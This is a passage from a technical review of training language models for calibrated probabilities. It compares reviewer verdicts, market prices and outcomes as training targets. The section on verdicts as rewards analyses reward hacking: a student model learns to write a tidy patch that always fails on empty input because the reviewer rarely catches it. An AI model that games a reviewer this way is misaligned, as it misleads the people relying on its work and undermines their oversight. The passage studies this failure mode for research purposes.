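Σ p_a(y_a − p_a)∇log p_a = Σ (y_a − p_a)∇p_a = −½∇Σ(p_a − y_a)².

The last expression is half the negative gradient of the Brier score, summed over the options. So on average, the student learns the same thing it would learn from the Brier rule.

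This works only because p_a is the student's probability of choosing the answer, and because the update treats the p_a in the reward as a fixed number. If the student instead wrote its confidence in its response, the same reward would teach it to write 0 every time, since a lower number would always get a higher reward.

Antunes and colleagues recommend the method only when the developer observes just the result of the chosen option. Their example is sending a court document to one of several offices. If that office was the wrong one, the developer doesn't learn which one was right. When the correct option is known, applying the scoring rule directly has the same optimum without the noise from random choices. For a yes-no question, the result of either choice reveals the correct answer, so direct scoring is always possible. The method also doesn't suit open-ended tasks such as writing code,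 because the probability of producing one exact patch is tiny even when the student is sure that the patch works.

### Verdicts as rewards

All of these rewards require someone who can tell whether the answer is correct. If the developer uses a weaker reviewer's verdict z instead, the reward becomes z − (p − z)², and the theory's results about correctness apply to approval instead. For each patch, the student maximizes its expected reward by stating m, the probability that the reviewer passes it. Its expected reward is then m², so it does best by writing the patch that the reviewer is most likely to pass.

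Suppose the student can write either of two patches for a bug. One is plain and usually works. The other is tidy and well commented but always fails on empty input, which the reviewer rarely checks.

| Patch | Chance of being correct | Chance of passing review | Expected reward from true outcomes | Expected reward from verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Tidy, fails on empty input | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |

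The student writes the plain patch and reports a probability of 0.80 when it is scored against true outcomes, but writes the tidy patch and reports 0.90 when it is scored against verdicts. In the second case, its calibration error is zero against verdicts and 0.90 against true outcomes. The result is the same if the reviewer gives probabilities and the developer uses them to weight the two possible rewards, in which case m is the average probability.

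A student that only rates other people's patches also inherits the reviewer's errors, but it can't change how often they occur. When the student writes the patches, it can increase its reward by finding the kinds that the reviewer misjudges. The AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested passed 91.4% of correct patches. If that rate applied to every correct patch, a flawless patch would earn a reward of 0.914², or about 0.84, and any faulty patch that passed more than 91.4% of the time would earn more.

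The reviewer's errors do limited damage if the error rates are the same for all patches and the reviewer does better than chance. The patch most likely to pass is then also the most likely to be correct, and the developer can correct the stated probability with the earlier formulas for known error rates. But training makes constant error rates less likely, because it favors incorrect patches that the reviewer passes. Error rates measured on the student's early patches may be much too low for its later ones.

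Choosing a different scoring rule can't solve this problem, because every rule would be applied to the same verdicts. Automatic checks can also give wrong verdicts. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers as correct only if they exactly matched the reference text, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong. The model's low calibration error on that dataset therefore means that its stated probabilities were close to the frequency of exact matches. For mathematics, they found that the automatic checker's errors could make training unstable, and they kept only problems with numerical answers. Tan and colleagues list errors in judging correctness as a limitation that may affect the stated probabilities, but they didn't measure the effect.

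Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, tested how much the judge's quality matters. Their judge is a 1.4-billion-parameter model that applies the same layers repeatedly before giving a probability for each possible answer. Reading its probabilities after fewer passes gives a weaker judge. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of similar size, to answer questions that require several facts, with the judge's probability for each answer as the only reward. They used the reference answers only for evaluation. Before training, SmolLM2-1.7B answered 37.0% of the questions correctly.

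| Passes before reading the judge's probability | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 51.1% |
| 8 | 52.1% |

The student improved a great deal when trained with the strongest version of the judge and no reference answers, but the weakest version produced no measurable gain. Early in training, the weakest judge still scored a right answer above a wrong one about 78% of the time, compared with 90% for the eight-pass judge. With the weakest judge, the student's answers also doubled in length, and their word overlap with the reference answers fell from 39.5% to 29.1%, although as many were correct as before.

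The experiment shows that training can change a student's answers to suit a weak judge without making them more accurate. It doesn't show how good a judge has to be in general, because it used one dataset and one student, and all the judges were versions of the same model. It also didn't test whether a student becomes calibrated to the verdicts instead of the truth, because the student gave answers without probabilities. The mathematics of proper scoring rules implies that it would, but neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested this with a deliberately unreliable judge. To test it, a developer could train on a weak reviewer's verdicts, get clean labels for a random sample of the student's answers at several points during training, and compare the student's stated probabilities with both the verdicts and the clean labels.

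## Are an overseer's probabilities a better training target than outcomes?

A developer who has both an overseer's probability and the eventual outcome for the same case can train on either. The outcome is right on average but noisy, because a yes-no result with true probability η has a variance of η(1 − η). The overseer's probability usually varies less, but it may be wrong on average, and more labels don't remove that bias.

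### How many outcomes it takes to beat the overseer

Suppose the student learns from n comparable cases that all have the same true probability η. The overseer's reports on them have a bias of b and a variance of s². The student's expected squared error is then

η(1 − η)/n if it trains on outcomes,
b² + s²/n if it trains on the overseer's reports.

Outcomes become the better target once

n > (η(1 − η) − s²)/b².

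If η = 0.5, b = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the break-even point is (0.25 − 0.01)/0.0025 = 96 cases. Because the formula squares the bias, doubling it cuts the number of cases to a quarter:

| Overseer's bias | Break-even at η = 0.5 | Break-even at η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 600 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 96 | 32 |
| 0.10 | 24 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 2 |

These are counts of comparable cases, not of all labels in the dataset. For a linear student that fits k parameters to N labels, n is roughly N/k, so a student with 50 parameters would need about 4,800 outcomes to reach n = 96. A student with good features from pretraining needs fewer labels, because it can learn more about one case from another.

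### Market prices as an overseer

Event forecasting is a good test of this trade-off because it provides both outcomes and probability estimates. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so traders often read a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that outcomes make sparse and delayed rewards. Prices are available much more often, but they can reflect herding, participants' mistakes and thin trading.

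The bias can be large. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. When a Kalshi contract was priced at 0.75, the estimated probability of the event was 0.886 for politics and 0.691 for weather. If prices had no other errors, outcomes would become the better training target after about 6 comparable questions for politics and about 60 for weather. A developer can remove much of this bias by recalibrating the prices before training. However, Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in bias between types of market could be statistical noise, so a separate correction for each type may not be reliable.

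Prices also tend to be too close to 50% when the event is more than a month away. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that some language models beat the market far in advance, while the market was more accurate shortly before the result. In *TimeSeek* (2026), models were most competitive early in a market's life and on questions where the market was unsure. Early prices are therefore the most likely to limit a capable student's accuracy.

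### Levy's experiments

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, compared the two kinds of target in a simulation. Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one condition, the reward depended on the distance between the model's answer and the correct one. In another, Levy treated the correct answer as the percentage chance of a "yes", drew an outcome at random, and rewarded the model for being close to it. If the correct answer was 40, for example, the outcome had a 40% chance of being 100 ("yes") and was otherwise 0. A third condition rewarded only the correct format.

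| Reward | Share of answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| Distance from the true number | about 0.75 |
| Distance from a random outcome | about 0.65 |
| Format only | about 0.675 |

Training on random outcomes was usually no better than giving no useful feedback. It did worse than training on true probabilities by about four standard deviations, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.025.

The simulation shows how noise harms training, but it doesn't show that a real overseer's probabilities are a better target than outcomes. The simulated probabilities were exact, so b was zero and training on outcomes could never have done better. The student also trained on only 512 examples. The training algorithm divided rewards by their standard deviation, which distorts learning from yes-no outcomes but not from a fixed probability. Levy added a note in October 2026 that this weakens the outcome-based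 results.

For the main experiment, Levy used current prices as labels for the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket. The models saw each question once, with a short AI-written summary of the news. The table gives their average cross-entropy from the market price, where lower is better:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.661 | 0.415 |
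| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 | – |

Larger models didn't end up closer to the market, probably because the summaries limited what any of them could learn. One summary wrongly implied that an event had already happened, and the trained model gave it a 100% probability when the market price was below 1%. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the small trained models did.

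Levy also trained models on the outcomes of resolved questions, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. The comparison isn't fair because those runs used questions from other websites and a Wikipedia tool instead of news summaries. The models may have become stuck, because if every response to a question says 50%, all the rewards are equal and training has nothing to reinforce. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't obviously explain the result, since it usually pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1.

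### Closer to the market or closer to the truth?

A student's distance from market prices can't show that it beats the market, because a perfect copy of the price gets the best possible score. Suppose the market gives 60% to events that happen 80% of the time:

| Student states | Cross-entropy from the price | Cross-entropy from outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.592 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 | 0.500 |

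When a developer scores a student model against the market price, the model gets a worse score for departing from the price, even if its forecast is more accurate. Levy's trained models were closer to the market than Claude was, and they may well have been more accurate too, but only outcomes could confirm that.

Scoring students against market prices works under the same condition as Witkowski and colleagues' proxy scores, which is that the price must be right on average given everything the students know. The condition fails if a student has noticed something the market missed. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows that if the condition holds and the price also varies less than the outcome, comparing students by their scores against the price is more precise than comparing them by their scores against the outcome.

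### Students trained on outcomes

Larger experiments show that students can learn from outcomes despite the noise. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) collected news articles published up to a given date, generated yes-no questions about what would happen next, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the questions with answers from later articles. They discarded questions that Gemini couldn't answer with high confidence.

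The student, Qwen3-32B, trained on 5,120 of these questions. Its reward was the logarithmic score, and training omitted the division by the standard deviation. The test sets were 500 later questions generated in the same way and 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

| Model | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated | ECE, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
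| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Before training, the model's forecasts were barely better than a constant 50%. Afterwards, the model beat one seven times its size on both sets. Taking the median of several forecasts gave no comparable improvement, so the gain didn't come from averaging out the model's randomness.

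The "outcomes" in this study are themselves the judgments of an AI overseer whose advantage is access to later news. If the overseer tended to answer "no" whenever it found no coverage, for example, the student would learn to underestimate the probability of events that the press ignores.

Other teams have had similar results. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8 (0 is equivalent to always predicting 50%, and 100 is perfect), slightly ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison. This is equivalent to average logarithmic loss falling from 0.426 to 0.376. The gain was 7 points when the model received prepared research on each question, but only 3 without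 it. The trained model's errors also differed from those of other models, so the best combination of five forecasts included two from it.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an earlier 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 questions. With seven forecasts combined, the model matched OpenAI's o1 on accuracy and was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions generated from daily news, and it matched much larger models.

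These results do not show that outcomes are a better target than prices. Showing that would require training the same model on both for the same questions. Training on outcomes also does not guarantee that a student will beat the market. AlphaBet's average logarithmic loss was 0.73 higher than the crowd's before Ye and colleagues trained it, and still 0.40 higher afterward.

### Mixing the two targets

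A developer with both signals doesn't have to choose between them. If the student's target gives the outcome a weight of w and the overseer's report the rest, and their errors are independent, the expected squared error is

w²η(1 − η)/n + (1 − w)²(b² + s²/n).

The next table uses the first example's values, η = 0.5, b = 0.05 and s = 0.1, and gives the typical (root-mean-square) error:

| Comparable cases | Outcomes only | Overseer only | Best mixture | Best weight on outcomes |
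|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 12% |
| 96 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.036 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 91% |

Mixing helps most near the break-even point. Far from it, the better target alone does almost as well.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, use simulations to reach the same conclusion, that market prices are better targets when similar events are scarce and outcomes are better when such events are plentiful. They worry that a student trained only on prices will struggle to surpass the market, and that training too long on outcomes will push its forecasts toward 0% and 100%. They therefore recommend using both and discuss several ways to combine them.

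One way to use both the market price and the outcome is to add a penalty for departing from the price, with less weight when few people have traded. If the main reward is the logarithmic score and the penalty is the forward KL divergence, this method is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the price and the outcome. Another way is to give the student the price as an input and train it on outcomes. The student then only has to learn to recognize when the price is wrong, but it needs a price for every new question.

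A third method, which Danny Halawi and colleagues used in 2024, accepts any forecast within 15 percentage points of the price on the side of the actual outcome. If the price is 80%, forecasts from 80% to 95% count as correct when the event happens, and those from 65% to 80% do when it doesn't. This can make a student overconfident even when the market is right. Suppose the true probability is 80% and the student's forecasts are spread evenly from 65% to 95%. The accepted forecasts, which the student is trained on, then average 0.8 × 87.5% + 0.2 × 72.5% = 84.5%. If the training target were instead a weighted average of price and outcome, it would still average 80%.

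Lee and colleagues also suggest labeling an early forecast with a later market price. Suppose a rocket launch depends on a test next month that has a 50% chance of success. The launch has an 80% chance if the test succeeds and a 20% chance if it fails, so its true probability today is 50%. If traders think the test has a 70% chance of success, today's price is 62%. After the test, the price will be 80% or 20%, which averages 50%. The later price therefore removes the bias, and its variance is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the outcome. With 7 comparable cases, the average later price is expected to be more accurate than today's price, while the average outcome needs 18. This works because the traders misjudged the test. If they had instead misjudged the launch's chances given the test result, the later price would contain the same mistake.

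A system for forecasting company mergers puts several of these ideas into practice. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on past deals. The training target for the probability that a deal fails, without a better offer appearing, was

α × (failure probability implied by the share price a week later) + (1 − α) × (1 if the deal failed, 0 if not).

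The weight α on the market's probability is 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls smoothly to zero as the deal nears its end. If the share price implies a 10% chance of failure, the target at announcement is 0.73 for a deal that fails and 0.03 for one that doesn't. A weight of 0.3 cuts the variance from the outcome by about half (0.7² = 0.49) and adds only 30% of the market's bias.

On 404 later deals, the system had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.181 when the researchers trained it on outcomes alone and 0.199 for recalibrated market probabilities. Mixing in the market price mainly improved calibration, lowering the calibration term from 0.081 to 0.039, but it made the system slightly worse at telling risky deals from safe ones.

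These scores give failed and successful deals equal total weight, although about 84% of deals went through as announced. Such a score isn't proper for the actual probabilities, since a forecaster who knows only the base rate does best by stating 50%. The researchers also trained on extra copies of failed deals. So the system's lead over the market is weak evidence that its stated probabilities are more accurate. The comparison with and without the market price is fairer, because both versions were scored the same way and trained with the same extra copies.

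### One label each or ten?

The same trade between noise and variety arises when a developer decides how to spend a fixed number of annotations. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to predict what share of annotators would prefer one chatbot response to another. They bought about 50,000 votes in two ways. One student trained on 5,000 prompts, with the share of ten votes as a soft label. The other learned by reinforcement learning from 50,000 prompts with a single vote each, and a proper score as the reward. The table gives the mean squared distance from the share of ten votes on 1,000 new prompts:

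| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ten votes per prompt | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Supervised, with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| No fine-tuning, temperature scaling only | 0.084 | 0.117 |

A simple calculation suggests why collecting one vote per prompt can work better than collecting several votes on fewer prompts. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average preference for some kind of prompt and collects k votes on each of N prompts. The variance of the estimate is v/N + u/(Nk), where v is the variance in average preference between prompts and u is the average variance of a single vote on a given prompt. If the total number of votes, Nk, is fixed, increasing N shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. One vote per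 prompt is therefore best if extra prompts are free.

The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the training method changed along with the number of prompts. The supervised students learned to write the soft label as text, which isn't the same as minimizing a proper score of the number. On Qwen, training on single votes with the logarithmic reward did no better than supervised training with reasoning. The votes also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, as did the further votes used to measure success, so the study compares two ways of recording one overseer's opinions.

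### Weak overseers and rare outcomes

Event forecasting is unusually well suited to training on an overseer's probabilities, because a busy market is a strong overseer and a single outcome is weak evidence of how likely an event was when it could have gone either way. In code review, by contrast, the reviewer may be badly biased, like the AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested. The code also often determines whether a patch works, so η is close to 0 or 1 and a reliable test result has almost no noise.

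Judgments are usually much easier to collect than outcomes. But however many judgments the developer has, outcomes are the better training target once there are more than η(1 − η)/b² of them for each kind of case, where η is the true probability and b is the overseer's bias. If η = 0.5 and b = 0.2, seven outcomes of each kind are enough.

Rare failures are harder to estimate from outcomes. If a kind of patch fails 1% of the time and the reviewer says 0.5%, the reviewer's bias is only 0.005, and the developer needs about 400 outcomes to get a more accurate estimate. If the failure rate is one in 10,000 and the reviewer again estimates half the true rate, the developer needs about 40,000. Each sample would contain about four failures. In general, if the reviewer's estimate is off by a fraction r of the true rate, the developer needs to see about 1/r² failures to do better, however rare they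 are. For dangers that have hardly ever occurred, even a poor overseer's estimates may therefore be a better training target than outcomes.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how to divide a budget between the two kinds of label. A small model's labels cost $0.10 each and true labels $1, in an imaginary currency. The student, Llama-3 8B, trained on the cheap labels first and the true ones second. The table gives its average accuracy with the best division of each budget:

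| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels from the small model |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

More capable students also needed fewer true labels. On a test of academic knowledge, 256 true labels drew out most of what Llama-3 70B knew but weren't reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter version. This suggests the break-even point falls as students improve, although the study measured accuracy, not calibration. If so, the overseer's labels lose their advantage soonest with the students furthest ahead of the overseer.

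All of this assumes that the outcome labels are unbiased, which may not be true when only some outcomes are observed. Suppose 60% of patches are correct, users report half of the faulty ones within a month, and the developer labels every other patch correct. The developer then labels 80% of patches correct, so the labels are as biased as a reviewer who overrates every patch by 0.2. Waiting longer or testing a random sample of the patches with no reported faults would reduce the bias.
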